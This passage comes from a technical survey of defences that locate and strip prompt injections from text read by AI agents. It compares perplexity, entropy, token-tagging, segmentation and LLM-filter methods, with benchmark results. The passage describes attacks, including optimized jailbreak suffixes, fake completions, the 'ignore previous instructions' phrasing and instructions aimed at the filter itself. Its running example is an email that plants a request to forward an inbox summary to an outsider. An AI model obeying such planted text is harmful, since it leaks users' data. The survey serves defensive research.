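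Jain and colleagues left open whether stronger optimizers would change the result, and later attack programs did produce readable text. One, AutoDAN, writes its suffix from left to right, picking each token both to make the harmful answer more likely and to keep the text readable. Another, AdvPrompter, trains a small language model to write the suffixes. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes perplexity as a constraint that attacks now have to satisfy in practice.

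*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured the perplexity of 21 texts before and after an attack by BEAST, a program that extends a text one plausible token at a time. The attack raised the average perplexity of nine texts and the maximum perplexity of only two. In the other 19, the most surprising passage was presumably in the original text, so a locator that marked that passage would have marked original words instead of the attack. Perplexity also varied so much between texts that any threshold would have produced many errors.

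Documents written to manipulate a search system show the same pattern. In *Someone Hid It* (2026), an attacker alters documents to interfere with a retrieval system that uses a language model. The changes raised the perplexity of the tested documents, but most still scored below the 100 most surprising documents in a collection of about 50,000, and none scored above the collection's maximum. A filter that removed the top 100 would have discarded mainly unaltered documents.

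Text that a model writes under subtle influence is even harder to flag. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write hidden instructions for an answering model, so that a grading model would give the answers higher grades. A 10-token windowed filter, set to flag at most 5% of normal answers, missed 90% of the influenced ones. Human annotators who knew about the possible attacks did little better, marking 14% of the influenced answers as attacked and 12% of the normal ones.

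No one had inserted a separate span into those answers, so they are an extreme case. In the same experiment, Alazraki and colleagues tested something closer to an injection by adding a sentence to normal answers. The sentence claimed that a large majority of people would give the answer the top rating. The annotators spotted every addition, but the filter missed 93%. It missed only 4% of answers with an attack phrase that a program had assembled word by word. The annotators evidently recognized the added sentence by its meaning or purpose, which surprisal doesn't measure.

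Writing fluently doesn't seem to make an attack much less effective. In Shi and colleagues' tests on an undefended Gemini 2.0, TAP, an attack that writes in natural language, succeeded close to 100% of the time in nearly all settings.

### Looking for a lasting change

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a small shift that persists over many tokens instead of a high peak. They measure entropy, which is the average surprisal the model expects just before it sees the next token:

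*H*ₜ = −Σᵥ P(*v* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) log P(*v* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Entropy is higher where more continuations are plausible. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that high entropy lets an attack program choose among many plausible tokens without making the text strange. A fluent suffix could therefore have ordinary surprisal but raised entropy.

The method needs a baseline to judge what counts as raised. It takes this from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer puts before the user's message. It subtracts the median entropy of the system prompt from each *H*ₜ and divides by a measure of the typical spread, which gives a standardized value *Z*ₜ. It then keeps a running total called CUSUM, for cumulative sum:

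*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ − *k*)

The total starts at zero, and the method raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold *h*. The constant *k* sets how much deviation the method ignores, and is zero in the main experiments. Suppose one token has a *Z* of 3 and the tokens after it have −0.5. The total jumps to 3 and returns to zero six tokens later. If a suffix instead averages 0.8 per token, the total keeps climbing and passes a threshold of 10 at about the thirteenth token. The method estimates that the suffix began just after the total was last at zero.

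Alshaalan and Rodrigues built their benchmark from 1,012 jailbreak prompts produced by five attack programs, including GCG, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST. They added 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen so that their perplexities had the same distribution as those of the three most fluent attacks. As intended, whole-text perplexity did no better than chance on this set. Across six models, it ranked a random attacked prompt above a random harmless one 46% to 51% of the time.

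The entropy method reached an F1 of 0.77 to 0.85 for detecting attacked prompts, depending on the model, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed filter. A detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.67 on this set. The gain was largest on LLaMA-2-7B (0.82 against 0.74) and almost zero on Vicuna-7B.

The improvement did not depend on entropy, since F1 rose to 0.87 when Alshaalan and Rodrigues fed ordinary surprisal into the same running total on LLaMA-2-7B. They kept entropy for the rest of the work because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline. The result suggests that windowed filters miss some of the information surprisal carries about fluent attacks, at least when the attack is long enough for small differences to add up.

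The entropy method's advantage also depended on setting the threshold with attacks from the same family. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues left one family out while setting the threshold and then tested on it, the entropy method averaged an F1 of 0.45 to 0.49, and the best windowed filter 0.47 to 0.51. F1 fell partly because each test included only one family of attacks but all the harmless prompts, but the entropy method also lost its lead.

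The method is still incomplete as a locator. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that set off an alarm were attacked prompts in which the alarm fired only inside the suffix. The rest were harmless prompts, so the alarm never fired before the suffix began in an attacked prompt. For windowed filters, the share with alarms only inside the suffix was 17% to 46%, partly because their windows often straddled the boundary. But this measure doesn't penalize late alarms, since the suffixes ran to the end of the prompt and an alarm anywhere inside them counted as correct. It also doesn't measure how close the estimated starting point was to the true one.

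The method doesn't estimate where the suffix ends. In the supplier's email, it might detect a change around token 41, but it couldn't identify the sign-off at token 56 as legitimate. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave indirect injection through retrieved text to future work. The baseline would need to be reconsidered for that setting, because an invoice or a page of code can differ from the system prompt in entropy even when there is no attack.

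### Three premises

Locating injections by surprisal assumes that injections read unnaturally, that unnatural text has high surprisal, and that the host text does not have high surprisal. All three assumptions hold for a GCG suffix in plain English prose, but other attacks violate at least one.

| Injected text | Does it read unnaturally? | Does it have high surprisal? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense suffix from an optimizer | Yes | Yes |
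| Readable request with a nonsense tail | Only the tail | Only the tail |
| Fluent text from an optimizer | Usually not | Rarely |
| Handwritten instruction | No | No, except perhaps its opening words |
| Instruction in a code or cipher | Yes | Not reliably |

The premise that injections read unnaturally is false for most injections found in the wild. The templates that Khodayari and colleagues found use ordinary language, and a model trained on web text may predict such phrases easily.

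A handwritten instruction interrupts the host text, so its opening words may be surprising. But the effect fades quickly because surprisal depends on all the preceding tokens, including the attacker's. Once the model has processed "Forward a summary of", the words "the inbox to" are no longer unexpected. Some later locators compare whole segments with their surroundings to detect the interruption more directly.

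Unnatural text can also be predictable. If an instruction is written as zeros and ones, with each digit as a separate token, there are only two options at each step, so perplexity is about 2, lower than for good prose. Similarly, Alon and Kamfonas found that prompts ending with 20 exclamation marks had a perplexity below 18.

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, tested this premise on about 20,000 prompts and five disguised versions of each, including reversed text, a simple letter-shifting cipher and Base64 encoding. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate the disguised prompts from the originals, but the average number of characters per token separated them with at least 99.7% accuracy when they pooled all the disguises. This works because tokenizers have single tokens for common words but build unfamiliar strings from short pieces. One 613-character passage took 128 tokens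 in English and 294 in cipher. The measure also works in a sliding window, which *Broken-Token* illustrates with an encoded passage inside normal text. However, it can't find an instruction in plain English, and a long tracking link in a legitimate email would probably look encoded too.

The premise that host text has low surprisal fails regardless of the attack. One typo, "goodd" for "good", raised the perplexity of the film sentence from 137 to 1,045. In the supplier's email, the most surprising tokens are probably the order number and the amount owed, which the clerk needs and no model could predict. A sanitizer that deleted them would damage the summary and leave the attacker's plainly worded request in place. An attacker who does use nonsense can also choose a host where it won't stand out, such as a page of source code or a log file.

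## Classifiers that mark the words of an instruction

Surprisal misses the forwarding request in the supplier's email because the request is plain English. A human reader would spot it because it tells an assistant to do something. In token tagging, a classifier learns to recognize such wording from labelled examples and estimates the probability that each token in a document belongs to an instruction. The technique comes from grammar software, which uses it to label words as nouns, verbs and so on.

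### How a tagger reads the email

A tagger typically uses an encoder, a language model that reads text but doesn't write any. The encoder represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In every layer, each token's numbers change in response to those of the other tokens, including later ones. After the last layer, token *i* has a list *h*ᵢ, and the tagger computes

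*p*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*)))

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the token belongs to an instruction. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and also adjusts the encoder's weights. Because *h*ᵢ depends on the whole text, the words on both sides of the token affect *p*ᵢ. For example, "Forward" could belong to a job title or a command, but the words after it, "a summary of the inbox to", suggest a command.

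The application then marks every token whose probability exceeds a threshold. For the supplier's email, the figures might look like this:

| Token | Probability | Marked at a threshold of 0.5? | Marked at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay" in "Pay by Friday" | 0.10 | No | No |
| First token of the separator | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| "Forward" | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| First token of the outside address | 0.85 | Yes | No |
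| First token of the sign-off | 0.02 | No | No |

At a threshold of 0.5, a sanitizer would delete the whole injection. At 0.9, it would delete the command but leave the separator and a stray email address. At 0.05, it would delete the whole injection and the supplier's request for payment.

Many tokens are only parts of words. The outside address might take up four tokens, and classifying each one separately could leave half the address in the document. When training CommandSans, Das and colleagues label only the first token of each word and ignore the rest. A program can then apply the prediction for the first token to the whole word.

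Training minimizes a quantity called weighted cross-entropy:

L = −Σᵢ [ω₁ *y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + ω₀ (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

The label *y*ᵢ is 1 for instruction tokens and 0 for the rest. Ordinary tokens usually outnumber instruction tokens, so without the weights ω₁ and ω₀ a tagger could do fairly well by giving every token a low probability. Das and colleagues make each weight inversely proportional to how common its class is. If the training texts had the email's proportions, 15 instruction tokens to 45 others, ω₁ would be three times ω₀. Giving an instruction token a probability of 0.1 would then add three times as much to the loss as giving an ordinary token a probability of 0.9.

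The weights also change what the probabilities mean. If instruction tokens have three times the weight of other tokens, the tagger minimizes its loss by giving 0.5 to a token that has a 25% chance of belonging to an instruction. A threshold of 0.5 therefore marks some tokens that probably don't belong to one, which may be acceptable when a miss is worse than a false alarm.

Tests by Das and colleagues suggest that the threshold matters, although they say their approach needs no calibration. The variant that found only a quarter of the instruction tokens in AgentDojo text scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that covers all possible thresholds, so a lower threshold would have found many more.

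### What CommandSans learns from

The rule that data should contain no instructions to an AI makes training easier, because a tagger that looks for any instruction can learn from harmless text, while one that looks only for malicious injections needs realistic examples of attacks, which are hard to collect. Das and colleagues took 2,000 samples from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software tools, and 2,000 from OpenOrca, a collection of requests and answers for training models to follow instructions. They used GPT-4 to mark the instructions in all 4,000 samples.

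They then trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder with 279 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The paper's main text gives this size for both versions of CommandSans, but an appendix lists a larger XLM-RoBERTa for the first. The encoder can read only 512 tokens at a time, so the program moves a window along longer documents in steps of 256 tokens. The supplier's email fits in one window, while a 2,000-token webpage needs seven. If a security article announces an example attack more than 512 tokens before quoting it, no window contains both the announcement and the quotation.

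A second version, which Das and colleagues mark with an asterisk, adds 5,431 artificial tool outputs. To make most of these, the researchers collected over 5,000 descriptions of real software tools and had GPT-4.1 write plausible outputs, noting which fields an outsider could fill in. Into those fields they inserted prompts from Qualifire, a collection of harmless prompts and attacks, in which GPT-4 had marked only the instructions to an AI. During training, they also inserted random characters and web markup into the text, gradually increasing the amount to 20%, because expert attackers had got past the first version by breaking up words with punctuation.

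### Results on five benchmarks

Das and colleagues compared both versions with a similar tagger trained to mark malicious injections instead of instructions. The table shows attack success rates on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No defence | Tagger for malicious injections | CommandSans | Starred version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 34.7% | 21.9% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
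| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.9% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| BIPIA | 57.1% | 56.5% | 13.8% | 26.5% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4 | 46.4% | 14.2% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| SEP | 68.3% | 65.1% | 8.8% | 5.7% |

On Agent Security Bench with GPT-4o, the injection tagger removed 79% of the injected tokens, CommandSans 95% and the starred version 98%.

The AgentDojo attack is written to look like an important message from the user. With GPT-4o, CommandSans reduced the attack's success rate from 92% to 12% on the Slack tasks. But on the travel tasks the rate rose from 11% to 22% with CommandSans, and stayed at 11% with the starred version of CommandSans.

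CommandSans raised the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 47% to 63%. Without attacks, completion rose from 69% to 74% for GPT-4o and fell from 79% to 68% for Gemini. Deleting text is unlikely to help an agent that isn't under attack, so GPT-4o's rise without attacks is probably due to chance. Chance may also explain part of Gemini's fall, since AgentDojo has only 97 tasks.

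The AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench results may be optimistic, because Das and colleagues used text from both benchmarks to monitor the taggers during development. The starred version was also trained on 460 samples written to resemble Agent Security Bench, which raised the tagger's F1 on that benchmark's text from 0.81 to 0.96. Results are more mixed on BIPIA, InjecAgent and SEP, which had no such role in development.

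The BIPIA benchmark hides varied instructions in realistic material and avoids stock phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". CommandSans cut attack success from 69% to 6% on questions about emails, from 62% to 4% on news summaries, and from 63% to 11% on tables, though the starred version lowered it only to 45% on tables. Neither version helped much on code, where malicious code stayed in the document after the tagger had removed the instruction.

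Das and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on tables and code to a lack of similar training data. That doesn't fully explain the tables, because the starred version had trained on thousands of structured tool outputs and still did worse than the first version. When they added 400 code samples to the starred version's training, agreement with GPT-4's labels fell on text from AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and they left the samples out.

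### Marking instructions or marking attacks

The injection tagger barely reduced attack success on BIPIA and SEP. In SEP, the injected request is a harmless question with a known answer, so there is little malice for a tagger to detect. This supports the decision to tag instructions of all kinds.

The size of the advantage is less certain, because the two taggers were trained on different texts as well as different labels. The injection tagger was trained only on artificial tool outputs containing Qualifire prompts. Every token of an attack prompt was labeled injected, and every token of a harmless prompt was labeled clean, even if it instructed an AI.

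In an appendix, Das and colleagues make a fairer comparison between two taggers with the same encoder, both trained on artificial tool outputs with Qualifire prompts inserted. Marking instructions instead of whole attack prompts raised F1 from 0.65 to 0.95 on AgentDojo text, but only from 0.71 to 0.73 on emails from the test with expert attackers. There was no gain on Agent Security Bench, where F1 was 0.69 and 0.68. The scoring also favours the instruction tagger, because GPT-4 supplied both its training labels and the labels used for scoring.

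On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases, the injection tagger did better than the first version of CommandSans. The attacks in this test all open with an explicit demand to ignore previous instructions. Such wording is easy to learn from examples of attacks but rarely occurs in harmless training data. The starred version, which was trained on both kinds of text, did best of the three.

### Deleting sentences and extracting injections

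A defence can also remove injected text without judging each token. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods. To train their models, they took about 19,000 passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia text, and inserted ordinary instructions into many of them. For testing, they put phishing, advertising and propaganda instructions into 900 passages from TriviaQA, whose documents are rougher web text. An attack counted as successful if, for example, a planted link appeared in the model's answer.

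The segmentation method splits a document into sentences, runs a detector on each one and discards those the detector flags. In the supplier's email, it could discard the sentence with the forwarding request and keep the rest. But if the attacker put the request in the same sentence as the sum owed, the method would have to discard both or keep both.

In the extraction method, a generative model reads the document and writes out the injected instruction. A program then finds the longest unbroken string that appears in both the output and the document, and deletes it from the document. Training gives extra weight to the first and last tokens of the injection, since these determine where the deletion starts and stops. If the model miscopies a word in the middle, the shared string ends there and part of the injection remains.

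The table shows how often each method removed the injection, with the range across five common attacks:

| Method and model | At the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, DeBERTa | 80–100% | 97–100% | 83–100% |
| Segmentation, Qwen2-1.5B | 96–98% | 95–98% | 97–99% |
| Extraction, Qwen2-1.5B | 62–94% | 42–91% | 95–100% |

Of the two detectors, DeBERTa, an encoder, did better on whole documents but worse on sentences. This fits Jia and colleagues' observation that detectors do poorly on fragments.

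Extraction was weakest against fake completions, which the models had not seen in training. In the middle of a document, these attacks succeeded against an undefended Qwen2-7B 78% of the time. Detection followed by extraction reduced this to 44%, and detection followed by segmentation reduced it to 2%. At the end of a document, where the undefended rate was 96%, extraction reduced it to 2% and segmentation to 17%. Attacks are also most effective at the end. Against an undefended Llama 3, the naive attack succeeded 4% of the time at the start and 47% at the end.

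Position also affects training. When Chen and colleagues trained document detectors on injections at only one position, accuracy fell sharply for injections elsewhere, especially if the training injections were all at the start or all at the end. Detectors trained on injections in the middle generalized better, but Chen and colleagues still recommend including all positions. A token tagger could have the same problem, because an encoder represents each token's position in its window. If every training injection came last, the tagger could learn to flag final sentences and then miss an injection like the one in the supplier's email, which comes before the sign-off.

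Unfamiliar documents also cause false alarms. The DeBERTa detector trained on SQuAD flagged none of the clean SQuAD passages but 12% of the clean TriviaQA passages. For Qwen2-0.5B, a smaller generative model, the rates were 0% and 27%. Training on fewer injected documents reduced the false alarms but made the detector miss more attacks.

A search found no learned token taggers published in 2026, and several of that year's sanitizers work on larger pieces of text. *AutoDojo* (2026), for example, tests defences that split tool outputs into sentences and delete those a DeBERTa classifier flags. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, use fixed rules to delete forged chat turns, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account has changed. The rule for text addressing the agent finds where the injection starts but not where it ends, and deletes everything from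 that start to the end of the tool output.

SPILLWAY reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack to zero with three models. However, one of its rules matches that attack's template, and a separate check blocks actions directed at unapproved recipients, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules find injections in general.

### Filters that write text

Generative filters use a model that can reason about the document and write an answer. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asks an off-the-shelf model whether a document contains an injection and, if so, to quote it. A program then deletes the quoted words from the document. Models often change spaces or punctuation when they quote, so the program looks for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them. This matching tolerates more copying errors than Chen and colleagues' extraction method,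 but if the model leaves a legitimate sentence out of the middle of its quotation, the program deletes that sentence too.

The PromptArmor team tested several filtering models on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of four attacks achieved it.

| Filtering model | Clean tool outputs flagged | Injected outputs missed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
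| None | – | – | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Attack success is lower with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini as the filter than with CommandSans on the same benchmark, although the agents and attacks differ. The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the model's capability. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injected outputs until the prompt included a definition of prompt injection. Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters, flagged 63% of clean outputs when it answered directly and missed 76% of injected ones when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors. Newer models are much more capable than any of these, so they would probably filter such attacks at least as well.

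Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, train a filter model that takes the user's request and the untrusted data, and writes out the data without the injection. They first considered deleting every command, but some commands are part of what the user needs. One AgentDojo email, for instance, is a to-do list for the week. DataFilter therefore learns to remove malicious injections and any other commands unrelated to the user's task.

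Wang and colleagues report that DataFilter reduced the average attack success rate across SEP, InjecAgent and AgentDojo from over 40% to 2.2%, compared with 5.9% for PromptArmor. Average utility fell by 1.0% with DataFilter and by 4.1% with PromptArmor.

Zhong and colleagues obtained weaker results when they prompted two models to locate and remove the injections in FIPI. GPT-3.5 reduced attack success from 61–86% to 8–10%, and a DeepSeek model reduced it to 18–22%. With DeepSeek, attacks that tell the model to ignore its instructions succeeded less than 4% of the time, but fake completions still succeeded 34–46% of the time, perhaps because an invented answer looks like a normal part of the document. At most 0.2% of attacks succeeded overall against their own locator, which uses attention weights, but they had trained it on the same kinds of attack.

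Simple filters can also do well on static attacks. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), a filter that deleted segments containing suspicious keywords and patterns reduced compliance with planted instructions from 88% to 13% and removed none of the legitimate text. A large reduction on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a filter has learned what makes text an instruction.

Filters that generate text also tend to need more computation. An encoder computes the probabilities for a whole window at once, while a generative model writes one token at a time. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a model reproduces a text with tags around the relevant parts, its output grows with the length of the text. The same is true of DataFilter, because it rewrites the document. PromptArmor's model writes only a verdict and a quotation, so its output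 is much shorter when the document is clean.

### When the filter can follow instructions

A generative filter, like the assistant it protects, can follow instructions in the text it reads, so an attacker can address instructions to both. In the supplier's email, the attacker could use the delivery note to instruct any security program to report that the message is clean, and then instruct the assistant to forward the inbox summary. A similar attack worked on GPT-4 when Das and colleagues used it to label text.

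Das and colleagues conclude that a filter should be just capable enough to recognize instructions but unable to follow them. An encoder meets this requirement because it can only output probabilities, so it can't obey a sentence telling it to skip the next passage. An attacker can still cause errors, but has to find unusual wording that the encoder misclassifies.

The PromptArmor results suggest that a model can be vulnerable to injection and still be a good filter. GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's task in more than half of the cases as an undefended agent, but no attack succeeded when it was used as a filter. Most of those attacks were written to influence the agent, not a filter. Shi, Zhu and colleagues also tested attacks that a program revised using feedback from the protected agent, and 0.3% succeeded. So the weakness that Das and colleagues found is real, but it may rarely affect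 a capable model with a careful prompt.

A small tagger can perform well on text like its training data, as the AgentDojo results show, but it has little general knowledge to apply to other kinds of text. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that a tagger like CommandSans may wrongly mark authoritative language in professional documents, such as "shall" in a contract or "management directs" in a financial report. This is a hypothesis, since CommandSans has no published results on such documents. CommandSans can also miss injected instructions, and one expert attacker got past it by presenting a demand as a compliance rule.

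CommandSans also doesn't receive the user's request as input. Suppose the clerk tells the assistant to write a report by following the instructions for AI tools in the company's style guide. CommandSans would try to delete those instructions, because its rule makes no exception for instructions the user wants followed. DataFilter does receive the request, so it could in principle keep them.

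## Searching segment by segment and checking against the user's task

A tagger learns from labelled examples where instructions begin and end. Another kind of locator uses a detector. PromptLocate, by Jia and colleagues, cuts a document into short segments, searches for the ones that trigger the detector, and then looks for injected data next to them. A more recent method also works segment by segment, but it compares each sentence with the user's request instead of using a detector.

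### Known-answer detection and DataSentinel

PromptLocate's detector relies on the same weakness that injections exploit. In known-answer detection, a program gives a language model a small task with a known answer, followed by the document. The task is to repeat a random string, called the secret key, and ignore the text after it. If the key is missing from the output, something in the document probably diverted the model, so the program flags the document. With *g* for the model, *s*_d for the task, *k* for the key and *x* for the document, the rule is

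flag *x* if *k* ∉ *g*(*s*_d ‖ *x*)

If the model read the supplier's email and started summarizing the inbox instead of repeating the key, that would reveal the injection. The attacker can't write the key into the delivery note because the program chooses it at random.

The ideal model for this job follows every instruction in a document but isn't diverted by ordinary text. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained a model to be more vulnerable to injection. Their training alternates between two steps. In one, a search program looks for a separator that lets an injection past the detection model while still making the backend model obey it. In the other, training adjusts the detection model to minimize

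−(average loss on injected documents) + β × (average loss on clean documents)

The loss is the total surprisal of the key's tokens, so training makes the key unlikely after an injected document and likely after a clean one. The constant β balances the two aims.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization. It flagged at most 1% of the clean texts for any task and missed at most 7% of the injections in any setting. Without the special training, known-answer detection flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of the injections from one optimized attack. But DataSentinel missed 87% of cases when the attack was designed to evade it and the user and the attacker both wanted a sentiment judgement. In these cases, the attacker could change the answer by altering the review, without adding a command.

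### Why the detector can't judge each segment alone

The simplest approach is to judge each segment separately, as Chen and colleagues did with sentences. But when Jia and colleagues applied DataSentinel this way, it missed 81% of the segments that contained injected text.

One reason is that a segment may contain too little of the command. If a cut falls after "Forward a summary of", neither half of the supplier's injection is likely to divert a model. Jia and colleagues tested an extreme case by splitting one injection across three consecutive product reviews. When a detector retrained for segments judged each review alone, it missed 32% of the injected reviews and flagged 44% of the clean ones. When PromptLocate used the same detector to search over groups of reviews, it missed 2% and flagged 1%.

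A short segment also lacks the context that would show it doesn't belong. In *WebSentinel*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge parts of webpages, such as forms and pop-ups. When GPT-4o could see the rest of the page, it missed 1% of injected pages and flagged 1% of clean ones. When it saw only the part, it missed 50% of injected pages and flagged 55% of clean ones. The attack in this test adds forms or copies of existing page elements, and a copy is hard to recognize without the original. Context may matter less for a plainly worded command.

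Jia and colleagues retrained DataSentinel on 500 clean and 500 injected segments, and the share of injections it missed fell from 81% to 63%. It may still have missed so many because each injected training example consists of the opening of a clean text followed by the opening of an injection, so the detector was not trained on fragments from the middle of an injection. PromptLocate's search gives it texts like those training examples.

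### How PromptLocate finds the instruction

PromptLocate first cuts the document at the end of every sentence and then makes further cuts within sentences. For these it uses word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model before the model considers context. It compares neighbouring words by the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ₊₁) = (*e*ᵢ · *e*ᵢ₊₁) / (|*e*ᵢ| |*e*ᵢ₊₁|)

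The program cuts wherever the similarity falls below a threshold. Jia and colleagues tried five values for it on a separate set of 556 documents and chose a threshold of zero.

Because these embeddings ignore context, a given pair of words has the same similarity wherever it occurs, so the cuts can't directly detect a change of topic. Still, the resulting segments are shorter than sentences and less likely to mix injected and host text. When Jia and colleagues inserted injections at random positions, 72% of the segments with injected text contained nothing else, compared with 55% when they cut only at sentence ends.

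The search then uses the retrained detector, which Jia and colleagues call the oracle. It looks for the shortest prefix, meaning a run of segments from the start of the document, that the oracle flags. Suppose a document has eight segments, with an injected instruction in segment 5 and its data in segment 6:

| Segments given to the oracle | Verdict | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Flagged | The document contains an injection |
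| 1 to 4 | Clear | The shortest flagged prefix ends at 5 or later |
| 1 to 6 | Flagged | It ends at 5 or 6 |
| 1 to 5 | Flagged | It ends at 5, so PromptLocate marks segment 5 |
| 1 to 4 and 6 to 8 | Clear | No instruction remains |

This is a binary search, which halves the range of possible endpoints with each query. Finding one segment among *n* takes about log₂ *n* queries, so three are enough for eight segments and ten for a thousand. If the oracle had flagged the remaining text in the last row, PromptLocate would have searched it again for another instruction.

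### How PromptLocate finds the injected data

The oracle clears segment 6 because the segment contains no command. To find such data, PromptLocate assumes that it follows its instruction and doesn't fit the host text. Suppose segment *a* contains an instruction, and segments *a*+1 to *b* are the ones between it and the next instruction, or the end of the document. For each possible endpoint *j*, PromptLocate treats segments *a*+1 to *j* as injected data and the rest, *j*+1 to *b*, as host text. It then computes a contextual inconsistency score:

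CIS(*j*) = log P(*S*[*j*+1 … *b*] | *s*, *C*) − log P(*S*[*j*+1 … *b*] | *s*, *C*, *S*[*a*+1 … *j*])

Here *s* is the user's request, *C* is the unmarked text before segment *a*, and *S*[…] is a run of segments. The probabilities come from a small surrogate model, GPT-2 in the experiments. A positive score means the supposed data makes the rest of the text less likely.

In the example, *a* is 5 and *b* is 8. Suppose GPT-2 gives segments 7 and 8 a log probability of −60 when they follow the user's request and segments 1 to 4, but −66 when segment 6 comes in between. Then CIS(6) = −60 − (−66) = 6. Since the score is positive, PromptLocate runs the oracle on the document without segments 5 and 6. If the oracle classifies the result as clean, PromptLocate marks segment 6 and keeps segments 7 and 8. In general, it takes the smallest *j* that passes both checks, and if none does, it marks everything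 up to *b*.

The procedure treats every instruction as having data after it, so it always marks at least one segment after the last instruction, if any segment follows. In the supplier's email, it would delete the sign-off along with the forwarding request. Losing the sign-off does no harm, but if the sum owed came right after the request instead, the clerk could lose that.

### What the binary search assumes

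Binary search works only if a flagged prefix stays flagged when more text follows. Suppose the oracle flags segments 1 to 5 but clears 1 to 6 and 1 to 7, perhaps because the extra text weakens the instruction's effect on the detection model. After the oracle clears 1 to 4 and 1 to 6, the search narrows to segments 7 and 8. The oracle then clears 1 to 7, so the search marks segment 8, which is host text. The oracle has already cleared the remaining segments, 1 to 7, so the search stops with the instruction still in the document.

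A false alarm is less dangerous. If the oracle wrongly flagged segments 1 to 4, PromptLocate would mark one of them, check the remaining text and search again. It could still find segment 5, though the user would lose some host text.

Testing the prefixes one at a time from the start would avoid the assumption, because the scan would stop at the prefix containing segments 1 to 5, regardless of the oracle's output on longer prefixes. But it could take *n* queries for each marked segment instead of log₂ *n*.

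The search can also fail when the assumption holds. If a detector flags every text above a certain length, a flagged prefix stays flagged as it grows, but the search would find that length rather than the location of the injection.

### Results on short documents

Jia and colleagues ran PromptLocate on OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark that pairs each of seven user tasks with each of seven injected tasks. They tested 4,900 injected documents for each of seven attacks, and average ROUGE-L ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. Deleting the marked text reduced the model's average score on the attacker's task from 0.28–0.50 to 0.06–0.08. Methods that measure each segment's influence on the output reached a ROUGE-L of at most 0.78. Against the combined attack, PromptLocate scored 0.97, while the segmentation method by Chen and colleagues scored 0.53.

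On AgentDojo, ROUGE-L ranged from 0.81 for the Slack tasks to 0.96 for banking. Deleting the marked text reduced the attack success rate from 0.65 to zero on the banking tasks and from 0.23 to 0.06 on the office tasks.

The OpenPromptInjection documents are easy in two respects. They are short, at roughly 80 words on average, and the standard attacks put the injection at the end. PromptLocate then only has to find where the injection starts, because by default it marks everything after the last instruction. When Jia and colleagues inserted the combined attack at a random position, ROUGE-L fell from 0.97 to 0.92. They also removed or replaced parts of the method:

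| Version of PromptLocate | ROUGE-L, injection at the end | ROUGE-L, random position |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Cuts only at sentence ends | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cuts after every word | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Retrained oracle judges each segment alone | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| DataSentinel without retraining | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| DataSentinel without retraining judges each segment alone | 0.55 | 0.74 |
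| Known-answer detection with an ordinary model | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| No search for injected data | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Searching over prefixes helped DataSentinel a great deal before retraining but added only 0.01 afterwards. The small gain is surprising because the retrained oracle still missed 63% of the injected segments when it judged them alone. The search for injected data probably makes up for many of these misses. Once the oracle flags one segment, that search can mark the ones after it, whether they contain data or the rest of the command. About a quarter of the segments marked by that search did not come mainly from injected data.

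Cutting within sentences made little difference when the injection was at the end, but it raised ROUGE-L from 0.83 to 0.92 when the injection was at a random position, which can be in the middle of a sentence.

### Long documents

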